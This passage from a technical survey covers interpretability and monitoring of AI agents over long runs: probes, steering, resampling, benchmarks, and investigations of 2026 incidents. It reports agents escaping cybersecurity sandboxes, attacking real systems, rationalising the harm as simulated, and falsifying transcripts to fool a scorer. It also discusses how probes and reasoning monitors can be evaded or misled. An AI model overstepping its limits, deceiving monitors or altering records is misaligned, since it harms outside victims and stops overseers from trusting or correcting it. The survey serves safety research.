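Researchers also need to check that an intervention works at all. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, the researchers decided in advance to draw conclusions from steering only if it could change the answer when applied exactly where the model states it. Steering changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from it. Without that rule, they might have reported that the model doesn't use the information.

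Intervening on a signal that is supposed to be a plan should change both the outcome and how the model prepares for it, a standard cited in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026). In a coding agent, changing the plan would then alter which files the agent opens as well as its final edit.

### The checks in order of cost

The first four checks are enough if the signal is only used to predict failures, but the fifth is also needed to claim that the signal influences the run.

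1. **Test the probe's training procedure.** Shuffle the labels by run, then add a feature that contains the answer. This takes minutes on existing data.
2. **Train baselines on the log.** Use the run's length so far, counts of actions and the text, with the same labels and data splits as the probe. This needs no access to the model.
3. **Train on early steps and test on late ones.** The extra work is labelling the late steps, on the subject of the run itself.
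4. **Compare attempts at the same task by the same model.** This is free if the dataset has repeated attempts. Otherwise, it takes about ten runs per task.
5. **Change the signal within its normal range.** Include random directions and a case where the change must work. This requires the model's weights, many continuations and, for an agent, a restored copy of the environment for each one.

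## Watching live runs and investigating incidents

Someone studying a finished run can examine a curve of probe scores for as long as necessary. A monitor on a live run has to use the scores to make a decision, such as whether to stop the agent, before the next action takes effect. Incident investigators have more time, but they usually have the harder task of working out what the model's internal state was when it acted.

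### From many scores to one decision

The simplest rules use the average or the maximum of the scores so far. Suppose a probe for deception normally gives 0.05 but rises to 0.95 for 20 tokens in a run of 36,000. The average rises only from 0.05 to 0.0505, so an alarm based on it would miss the episode. An alarm based on the maximum would catch it, but a single token with a mistakenly high score would also set it off.

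A running total is a compromise:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the score at step *t*, and *k* is a level somewhat above the normal score. If *k* is 0.3 and the alarm sounds when *S* passes 0.65, three steps in a row at 0.55 bring *S* to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which sets off the alarm. A single step at 0.9 brings *S* to 0.6, and it then falls back to zero if the next scores are 0.1. This rule is good at catching a slow drift, but it can miss a single harmful action that comes without warning.

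False alarms add up whichever score the monitor uses. If each harmless step has a probability *p* of setting off an alarm and the steps are independent, a run of *n* steps has a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a probe raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% in a run of 52 steps, the median in Silva and colleagues' coding study, and 85% in a run of 1,880 steps. Real steps are not independent. An unusual but harmless task may set off the probe repeatedly, which concentrates the false alarms in a few runs and lowers the share of runs that have any. Setting the threshold using whole runs is therefore safer. This means taking the highest score from each of many harmless runs of realistic length and choosing a threshold that few of those scores exceed.

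The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what an alarm does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. A single flag blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a different classifier blocks only the action, and the agent can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the software prompts the user for a decision. A false alarm is much less disruptive in auto mode, so a higher rate is acceptable there.

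### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

The harm from a false alarm is easy to measure when a monitor is used to save computation. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) check an agent's run after each of its first six rounds. At each check, a logistic probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action and estimates the chance that the run will fail. If the estimate is above that round's threshold, the software abandons the run.

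The price is the successes that it abandons by mistake. If two checkpoints each let through 98% of the runs that would have succeeded, together they let through 98% when they stop the same runs and 96% when they stop different ones. With six checkpoints, the range is 88 to 98%. Limits on the individual checkpoints therefore do not determine the overall loss, and Ruan and colleagues instead searched for thresholds that work well together:

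1. For each checkpoint, choose a minimum share of successful runs to let through, from six options between 85% and 100%.
2. Set the threshold on one group of tasks, using a cautious statistical estimate of that share.
3. Simulate all 46,656 combinations on a second group of tasks. Among those that keep 2 percentage points more successes than required, pick the one that saves the most tokens.
4. Test this choice on a third group.

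They tried this on TextCraft, a text game in which the agent crafts items, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved.

| Environment and model | Best single checkpoint, keeping 90% of successes | Six checkpoints, keeping 90% | Six checkpoints, keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 60% | 45% |
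| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 30% | 47% | 27% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 35% | 17% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8% | 55% | 42% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 25% | 14% |

In the best case, keeping 90% of the successes while using 40% of the tokens gives about 2.3 times as many successes per token. In the worst case, it gives about 1.2 times as many. Total successes still fall by a tenth unless someone uses the saved tokens for new attempts, and Ruan and colleagues did not test reusing them this way.

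Much of the probe's success may come from recognising hard tasks, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found with coding agents. This hardly matters for saving tokens, since a run that will fail wastes them whatever the reason. But the stopped runs that would have succeeded would then come mostly from hard tasks, where success is rare and perhaps most valuable, and retrying those tasks would bring little. Ruan and colleagues have four or eight attempts at every task, so they could check both points with existing data.

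For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe saved 42% of tokens while keeping 95% of successes. A monitor that used only five simple measurements of behaviour, such as the model's confidence in its words and the number of earlier error messages, saved 10% while keeping the same share of successes. None of the five measurements described the task, so a classifier that read the task's text would have been a stronger baseline.

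The method is more conservative when it has little data to learn from. It saved only 1 to 4% of tokens in ALFWorld, a simulated household where Qwen3-1.7B seldom succeeds. A formal guarantee also requires many successful runs. If the checkpoints let through a share ρ of successful runs, the chance that *n* successful test runs all survive is ρⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that ρ is at least 0.98 requires 0.98ⁿ to be below 5%, which takes 149 successful runs even if all of them survive. For 0.99, it takes 299.

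Someone who knows that a run will probably fail still doesn't know what to repair. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a small network to read the hidden states of every step in a completed solution and identify the step where the solution failed. In ten tests, the network never did better than a rule based on length.

### Steering during a run

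A monitor could also try to correct a run instead of stopping it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes three ways to do this for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. The first is addition, the ordinary form of steering. The second is a floor, which raises any position below a minimum. Lu and colleagues used this operation to keep models in the assistant role, although they called it capping. The third is a cap, which lowers any position above a maximum.

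At every token of the model's reasoning, the software shifts the position along a direction by a fixed amount, caps it, or sets a floor for it. Suppose four tokens have positions 0.5, 1, 6 and 2 along a direction for cheating. Subtracting 2 changes all four, to −1.5, −1, 4 and 0. A cap of 3 changes only the third, to 3, and leaves ordinary reasoning unchanged. A lower cap would have a stronger effect but alter more tokens. A floor can add something that is missing, and the researchers used one to make the model refer to its developer's rules of conduct.

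Small side effects add up over a run, as false alarms do. The vector that fixed 85% of the web agent's invalid actions also broke 7% of its valid ones. If those errors are independent, a run with ten valid actions has a 52% chance of losing at least one. One remedy is to steer only when a detector fires. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) does this for agents that operate a screen, steering them towards ending the task only when it detects an instruction that cannot be carried out. The detector should read the hidden state before any edit, because after capping its reading can never exceed the cap.

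Steering works well on single choices. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports that earlier researchers could switch an agent from one tool to another by adding the difference between the average hidden states for the two, and the agent then wrote arguments that fitted the new tool. But those tests covered only a single turn in which the agent chose from a menu of tools, and an agent that picks the right tool at step 5 can still fail at step 30. The paper criticises steering research for treating the effect as a simple switch.

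### When written reasoning misleads the monitor

The main alternative to reading hidden states is to have another language model read what the agent writes, and this can work. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

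Incidents at Anthropic show how such a monitor can fail. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a company's database. Throughout, its reasoning described the internet as simulated.

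Anthropic later ran several text monitors over the transcripts of three of the incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier, actions blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Monitor that reads reasoning, actions flagged | about 1% | a few, after the model recognised harm | about 50% |
| Classifiers for hacking, turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |

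The second row is worrying because Mythos 5's repeated claim that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor that its actions were allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of them. But the research model's written reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written that it was doing harm. The third row is less reassuring than it looks because those classifiers respond to any hacking, which was the assigned task, and they flagged many turns before the models had left the exercise.

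People can be persuaded too. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports invalid justifications of the same kind in models from several developers and warns that these could make monitoring harder. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

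It is less clear that written reasoning is getting steadily worse as a guide. Lindsey gave this concern as one reason for the change in Anthropic's interpretability research, and training could cause such a decline. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, which may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. But biased reasoning has become less common in Anthropic's newest models. In Anthropic's tests, scored from 1 (best) to 10, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5 and mostly 4.5 to 5.9 for older models.

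Hidden states are valuable here because a model may represent something that it leaves out of its reasoning or argues against. They cannot help if the model's reasoning has led it to hold a false belief, because its internal state would then agree with the text. Anthropic's investigators had to work out which had happened.

### Reading a model's state after an incident

They used natural language autoencoders and the template lens on the recorded runs. A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in a paragraph. The template lens compares a hidden state with the average state just before a given word in a large body of text, so a high score for "perhaps" means the state resembles those that usually precede "perhaps".

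| Moment | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's reasoning calls the environment simulated | Template lens | Words of doubt raised at 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in matched text |
| The same, over 234 actions | Autoencoder | Descriptions for 44 actions (19%) indicate that the environment is real |
| Mythos 5, when questioned, says its actions are harmless | Autoencoder | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) show rationalisation |
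| The research model has established that its internet access is real | Autoencoder | Consistent signs of rationalisation as it finds reasons to continue |
| The research model says it would not attack real targets, then continues | Autoencoder | 10 of 210 answers (5%) show rationalisation |

For the two sets of answers, Anthropic counted a signal only if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five descriptions of the same answer.

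The results suggest that Mythos 5 sometimes had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own, with good reason. The 19% has no matching control, so nobody knows how often the descriptions would call the environment real in a simulated exercise. "Real" might also just mean that a website was working. Descriptions that mention building a justification may only be summarising the argument for continuing that the model was writing, rather than revealing rationalisation.

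In the last case, Anthropic also checked a control group of answers, in which the research model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. It found no reliable signs of rationalisation in them. This helps, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of these answers it checked. If 5% of such answers showed signs of rationalisation, a sample of thirty would still show none about a fifth of the time.

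Behavioural experiments gave clearer results. In one, the investigators stopped the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had decided to publish the software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. It then rose to about 40% after the agent software condensed the earlier text for the second time. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the accumulated text seems to have sustained its stated belief. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool results one by one without that text, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of actions.

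In another experiment, Anthropic edited the evidence just before the decision to publish. With signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it published about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reduced the publishing rate to zero, and the model still looked for a simulated route in 22% of those continuations. Because the experiment changed the stated belief and measured what the model then did, it is stronger evidence than the internal readings that this belief did not determine the action.

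A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the text, but in only 40% when three turns followed it. A live monitor should therefore intervene right before the harmful action rather than rely on an earlier warning.

Anthropic could explain Opus 4.7's behaviour without internal readings. The model wrote openly that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate of further actions against it from 69% to 23%.

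Anthropic had already reported in its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these were transgressive. Yet Anthropic says its testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Internal readings may show what a model represents during a bad action without showing how far it would go in an untested situation.

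### Investigations without internal readings

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July 2026. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute could not at first say when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

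Järviniemi and colleagues investigated by recreating the test, reading the model's reasoning and asking it questions. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They could find this mismatch without reading the model's internal states. But the model's answer doesn't show whether it represented the harm while attacking, because the question itself may have brought the harm to its attention. Reading its internal states from the original run could address this, if the method had passed a test on runs where the answer was known.

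The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had less to work with. According to Henry, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Their 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability".

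The transcripts were partly unreliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify them because they expected a scorer to read them, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even with the model's weights, recomputing the hidden states later would not have solved this problem, because an altered transcript produces the states of a model reading the altered text. Only readings stored during the run, where the agent could not reach them, would have provided an independent record.

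### Would training make the readings useless?

If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a probe detects deception, training could make the model less deceptive, or it could change the model's hidden states so that the probe no longer detects the deception. The second may be the smaller change, because a linear probe reads only one direction among thousands, and the information can move to another direction while the behaviour stays the same. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over training.

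Developers usually address this by keeping the readings out of training. When Anthropic built a version of its live classifier for training environments, it modified the classifier so that models would have no incentive to evade it. This is the right policy, but the separation can fail by accident, as it did with the chain of thought. Some pressure to evade a monitor also remains when nobody trains on it directly. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking. If developers always discard what a monitor catches, the models they keep will tend to be those with problems it misses. This selection is much weaker than a reward applied throughout training, because it happens only a few times.

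Henry argues that a model must represent a concept to act on it, so there should be a representation to read. Even if that is true, a probe trained last month may read the wrong direction. Developers would have to retrain it on new examples, and to find those they would need some other way of recognising the behaviour.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry quotes, offers a more modest defence. He argues that an unreliable monitor is still worth having if it has some signal and its errors differ from those of the other safeguards. If a text monitor and a probe each catch half of all incidents, together they catch three quarters when their misses are independent, but only half when they miss the same ones. Mythos 5 is a hard case for this argument. The text that misled the monitor was also in the model's context and helped shape its hidden states, and only 19% of the relevant actions showed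 a sign that the environment was real. Developers could measure the overlap by testing both monitors on the same harmful runs and counting how many escape both.

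## Scaling to long runs, large models and many agents

The runs that people most want explained, such as the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, can last for more than a thousand steps and involve models whose internals only their developers can inspect. Most methods so far have worked on short runs of small models.

### Fewer restarts

Resampling has the steepest cost. Take a coding run of 52 steps and 36,000 tokens, the medians in Silva and colleagues' study. Restarting it 100 times from every step means 5,200 continuations. A restart from the first step has nearly the whole run ahead of it and one from the last step has almost nothing, so the average continuation is half a run, or 18,000 tokens. The total is

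52 × 100 × 18,000 ≈ 94 million tokens

or 2,600 times the length of the run. Each continuation also needs its own copy of the environment, in which it has to run its commands and tests.

Researchers already leave out long runs for this reason. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, sampled 50 continuations at each step of small Qwen models' solutions to mathematics problems. For a model with thinking switched on, they dropped the 19% of solutions that were longer than 600 steps.

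Testing every step separately gives many false alarms, so they assume that the chance of reaching the final answer stays level for a while and then jumps. If it stays level for 40 steps, all 2,000 samples from those steps help to estimate it. They count a step as consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare. In one geometry solution, a step that questioned the coordinates of a point raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, while a similar-sounding check 85 steps earlier had no effect. *Forking Fast* (2026) uses a statistical model of the same general pattern to separate real turning points from noise when samples are scarce. Adding samples reduces the error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many.

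If most steps don't matter, there is no need to restart from all of them. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) searches from coarse to fine:

1. Save the agent's container (its files and installed software) at the start, every 5 steps up to step 50, every 10 steps after that, and just before the end.
2. Estimate the chance of success from each saved point by letting the agent continue many times.
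3. Find neighbouring points whose estimates differ by at least 0.25, and take up to three such pairs, largest difference first.
4. Test the midpoint of each pair, and keep halving until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.

For the 52-step run, this means 12 saved points and about three midpoints for a single drop. With 100 continuations per point, the total falls from 94 million tokens to about 27 million. The saving grows with the length of the run, because a 500-step run would need only about 60 points.

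The search can miss a mistake that the agent repairs before the next saved point, although such a mistake rarely matters to the outcome. Gradual change is a more serious problem. Du and colleagues sorted wrong answers by how the model came to favour them. With thinking switched on, the chance of the wrong answer climbed gradually in 59% of cases, and a single step accounted for at least half of the climb in only 24%. When the change is gradual, halving the interval would lead only to the largest of many small drops. The method also discards any run whose replayed commands give different results from the original, so it provides the least evidence about unpredictable environments.

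Measurements that take less compute can help choose the moments worth resampling. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds the run fixed up to one decision, edits what the model sees, and samples only that decision. Sampling every decision in the coding run 100 times would take at most 3.6 million tokens, but would show only what changes the next action. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks one span of reasoning at a time and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. This requires no new text, and it added 32 to 74% overhead when used in training. However, in *Thought Anchors*, the closely related method of blocking attention to a sentence gave results that agreed only weakly with those from resampling.

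*VERSE* (2026) replays an agent's recorded commands without calling a model. It runs a subset of the commands in a fresh container and checks whether the same tests fail. Of 235 reduced sets of commands that reproduced a failure, 230 still contained at least one of the agent's edits. The method can find the edit that broke the program, and resampling can then start from the agent's decision to make that edit.

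Researchers should include a few random moments, however they choose the rest. If they resample only where a "confusion" feature is high and find turning points there, they can't tell whether turning points are equally common elsewhere.

### Who reads the readings

Human attention is an even tighter limit than compute. Describing every token with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) would produce hundreds of times as much text as the run itself.

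*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests a remedy, which is to describe the average of *w* neighbouring hidden states:

*h̄*(*t*) = (1/*w*) Σ *h*(*t* − *i*)/‖*h*(*t* − *i*)‖, for *i* from 0 to *w* − 1

Dividing by each state's length stops a few large states from dominating. With windows of 256 tokens, the coding run needs about 140 descriptions. At 500 tokens each, the descriptions together would still be twice as long as the run.

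Averaging over a window helps answer some questions and makes others harder to answer. When Qwen3-8B invented a record because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the made-up passage. Wider windows made the descriptions more likely to mention the invention, until the window was longer than the passage. A secret word that the model was hiding showed up mainly at the start of its reply, so any averaging diluted it. Training the NLA on windows of several widths reduced this dilution. It would be sensible to read wide windows first, then narrow ones where something looks odd.

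Researchers increasingly have other models do this reading, starting with the plain transcript. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the mistaken step in failed runs from Who&When, a multi-agent benchmark. They also trained a linear probe to score each step from the hidden state at its last token. The table shows how often each approach picked the step labelled as the mistake.

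| Method | Short runs (average 9 steps) | Long runs (average 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model for each set, prompted | 52% | 39% |
| Qwen 7B, best of three prompts | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen 7B, probe | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen 7B, grafting | 30% | 11% |

Grafting takes a vote among the attention heads that best locate the mistaken step, then pushes the heads that write the answer towards the winning step.

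Zheng and colleagues conclude that models encode where a failure occurred but do not report it. This may be right, but only the probe was trained on labelled failures, and it could have learned how early in a run the labelled mistakes tend to occur. The test sets were also small. The published percentages are consistent with 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the best result on long runs would be 11 correct answers out of 28.

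Du and colleagues found a similar limit with reasoning. Models that judged the importance of steps from the text did better than a baseline that used only how common consequential steps were, but their errors were much larger than sampling noise alone would explain. Training a model to judge importance helped a lot with wrong solutions and much less with correct ones. Reading the text is useful for finding candidate steps, but someone still has to test them by running the model again.

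### Agents that run experiments

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also automated the test. The system samples 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour returns. Another model judges whether the experiments support the explanation.

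In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B misread a function that produced random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The misreading came from the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, and anyone can check the result by repeating the edits.

Most of these cases are ordinary conversations. Applying ten edits with 30 samples each to the median coding run would take about 11 million tokens if every sample ran from the start. The agent's choice of experiments would also matter more, because a long run contains far more things to edit.

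Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether internal readings would help. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also consult an SAE, an NLA, or a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. None of these tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, and this held for predictors from three companies. They also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on improving how the predictor used the tools, without success.

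The outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. This is a serious negative result for anyone who hopes an agent can produce a causal explanation from a large set of readings. It doesn't rule out other uses. NLAs helped agents uncover a hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the task was to discover something absent from the transcript. That objective was also implanted by training, which may make it easier to read than a natural behaviour. And the predictors could only read hidden states, not change them.

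*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that had to explain what individual attention heads and MLPs do. The agent chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often matched those in six published studies. A simpler version that read a fixed set of results once also often matched them.

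The match was weak evidence. The agent showed signs of memorising at least one of the studies and could guess others from superficial clues. Some published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples. Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If the agent labels two components as doing the same job, swapping them should make little difference.

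*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes a second agent that reviews a research agent's plan, code and findings. It checks whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding helps to predict new cases. Some research agents had claimed to remove components and measure the effect when their code did not. A reviewer that reads only the final report would miss this. Tan concedes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewer.

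More computation hasn't removed these difficulties. In *Pando* (2026), Claude Code spent 25.5 hours and about $600 trying 78 versions of an interpretability agent. Accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 percentage points over a good existing method, a gain that could be due to chance. The agent did become somewhat better at identifying which information the target model used.

### What a benchmark for agents would need

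To compare any of these investigators fairly, researchers need runs for which they know the right explanation. Aghzal and colleagues made this the first item in their roadmap of May 2026. A benchmark, they argue, must specify:

- a model, a task and an environment in which the agent acts;
- the distribution of runs from which the examples come;
- a known failure that develops over the run, and what triggered it;
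- what counts as a correct explanation of the model's internal computation, and a way to judge whether a proposed one is faithful, complete and actionable.

The last requirement is the hardest. One could call an explanation faithful if changing the internal state it names changes the failure, complete if removing that state removes most of the failure, and actionable if it leads to a better repair than someone could devise from the transcript. These tests would not require a single official description of the mechanism, which matters because two correct descriptions can differ in detail.

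Several benchmarks meet some of the listed requirements. Who&When labels the earliest step that caused a failure. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes its successor, Who&When Pro, which replays the beginning of a successful run and then inserts an error. Because the error is inserted, the trigger is known, but it may differ from the errors the agent makes by itself. Chen and colleagues provide a procedure for labelling runs from new models. Their rule of one primary cause per run keeps the labels consistent but fits poorly when a failure requires two mistakes.

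*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis by replaying the run, so it needs no label. The investigator names a step and a replacement action, and the benchmark measures whether the replacement improves the outcome. It also replays the original action for comparison, so that a lucky rerun doesn't count as a correct diagnosis. In a second part, the investigator has to act during the run, just before a step that cannot be undone. This comes closest to the purpose of monitoring, but an action can repair a run without reversing what went wrong.

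| Benchmark | What it establishes | Internal mechanism known? |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Annotated mistaken step | No |
| Who&When Pro | Inserted error | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Annotated cause and, for some runs, chains | No |
| *ReplayRCA* | Effect of replacing an action | No |

In November, Aghzal and colleagues repeated that no benchmark existed for the internal mechanisms of agents. Researchers could start by training an agent to fail in a particular way, such as abandoning its goal after a certain kind of error message. They would know the trigger, and could narrow down the mechanism by comparing the agent with a copy that lacked this training. Karvonen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since tools that succeed on implanted behaviour may fail on natural behaviour.

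### A company's case for code

Martian, an interpretability company, offers a $1 million prize for work on these problems, with a focus on code generation. It lists four possible criticisms of the field: explanations do not generalise, engineers cannot use them, they cover only fragments of a model, and the methods do not scale. It wants benchmarks that compare interpretability with simple alternatives such as prompting and further training, and that check whether a repair breaks something else.

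Martian argues for code because programs have exact meanings, leave execution traces and come with tests, and because coding agents are already widely used. Its *Beyond Static Mechanistic Interpretability* extends this argument to long tasks. Planning, commitment and some failures appear only when a task is long, so the paper proposes studying a few high-value parts of a run, predicting failure early, and intervening before the run ends.

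This view comes from a company with a commercial interest in the field, but code is a sound choice because a researcher can save a coding agent's environment, rerun it and score the result automatically. However, the tests check only the program, not the explanation of the model that wrote it. A program's execution trace shows what the program did, but not why the model chose it. Early prediction may also be difficult, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that probes in the first ten turns could barely distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task.

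### Closed models

Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of the leading closed models. Zheng and colleagues could prompt GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but they trained probes only on open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The web-agent study also used a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Anthropic's researchers used NLAs while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. The paper's own experiments use Qwen3-8B, so other researchers can repeat them.

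Results from small models may not hold for large ones. NLA descriptions helped Qwen3-8B judge a writer's native language, but Opus 4.8 could do this much more accurately from the text alone, so the descriptions had less to add. Tests of hidden knowledge therefore have to change as models improve. Aghzal and colleagues also ask whether, if a web agent has a circuit for planning, a coding agent has an equivalent one. Nobody has shown this either way.

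Some methods need less access to the model than others. Anyone who can call a model can edit its prompt or resample its actions. Restarting it partway through its reasoning requires the full reasoning text, which developers may withhold, and probes require the hidden states. A developer could run an outside group's probe and return only the scores, but the group would need some assurance that the developer had applied it to the right model and to all the runs.

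### Reasoning without written tokens

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing anything, which leaves a text monitor with nothing to read. In the design that Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied, the model reserves *K* positions before its answer. At each one it takes the final-layer hidden state from the previous position and uses it directly as the next input:

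*z*ₖ = *h*(position before slot *k*, last layer)

The model feeds that state back in unchanged, instead of converting it to a word and feeding in the word's vector as in ordinary generation. Researchers call a state passed on this way a continuous thought.

This should suit process tracking in one respect, because each state on the path feeds directly into the next, as in Elman's recurrent network. But resampling is less useful. The model computes the continuous thoughts without any random choice, so restarting in the middle produces the same thoughts again. To get different thoughts, researchers have to change the vectors.

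Chang and colleagues first compared continuous thoughts with hidden states from written solutions to the same problems, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. A linear map from one to the other raised their cosine similarity by 0.61. They then intervened:

| Change to the continuous thoughts | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early one towards an answer | 21.5% |
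| Move an early one along the gradient for the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace all of them with those from another problem | 2.5% |

The paper concludes that the continuous thoughts are faithful records of reasoning steps and that the early ones are critical, but its results support a weaker claim. Nearly 90% of answers stayed the same without any continuous thoughts, so the model did not need them on most problems. The two edits with the largest effects used information about the desired answer, so they show that the vectors can carry an answer, but not that they normally do. Swapping in another problem's written reasoning changed 95% of answers, while swapping in another problem's continuous thoughts changed only 2.5%. A model that could not solve its problems without continuous thoughts would be a much better test.

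### Many agents at once

When several agents share a task, each has its own hidden states, and they may run on different models. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining each part will not explain the whole. For example, an agent might misread an image at one step, which could limit another agent's reasoning two steps later, affect a choice of tool two steps after that, and cause a visible failure at the seventh step. An investigator would have a map of important pixels, a list of important words and a log of commands, but no common unit for comparing them. If the system serves many users at once, the investigator would also have to work out which explanations belong to the failed request.

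They also object to dividing credit among the parts with Shapley values. Removing the agent that reads the input leaves the others with nothing to work on, so many of the combinations in the calculation are meaningless. This is a good objection to removing agents, but Shah's method avoids the problem by redrawing a step's output from the same model, so the system still works. The amount of computation is harder to avoid. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs, although a sample of the combinations would give an estimate.

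Zhu and colleagues call for tools that trace errors across agents and over time, and propose judging these tools by whether they help people prevent failures. They report no experiment, and they may overstate how hard it is to connect what happens in different agents. Language-model agents usually influence one another through messages, files and other changes to a shared environment. A complete record of these would contain whatever passed between the agents, so investigators would need hidden states only to explain what each agent did with it. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) also treats traces in the shared environment as a source of explanation, and adds that investigators can question the agents. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in altered some of their transcripts, so the record has to be kept where agents can't change it.

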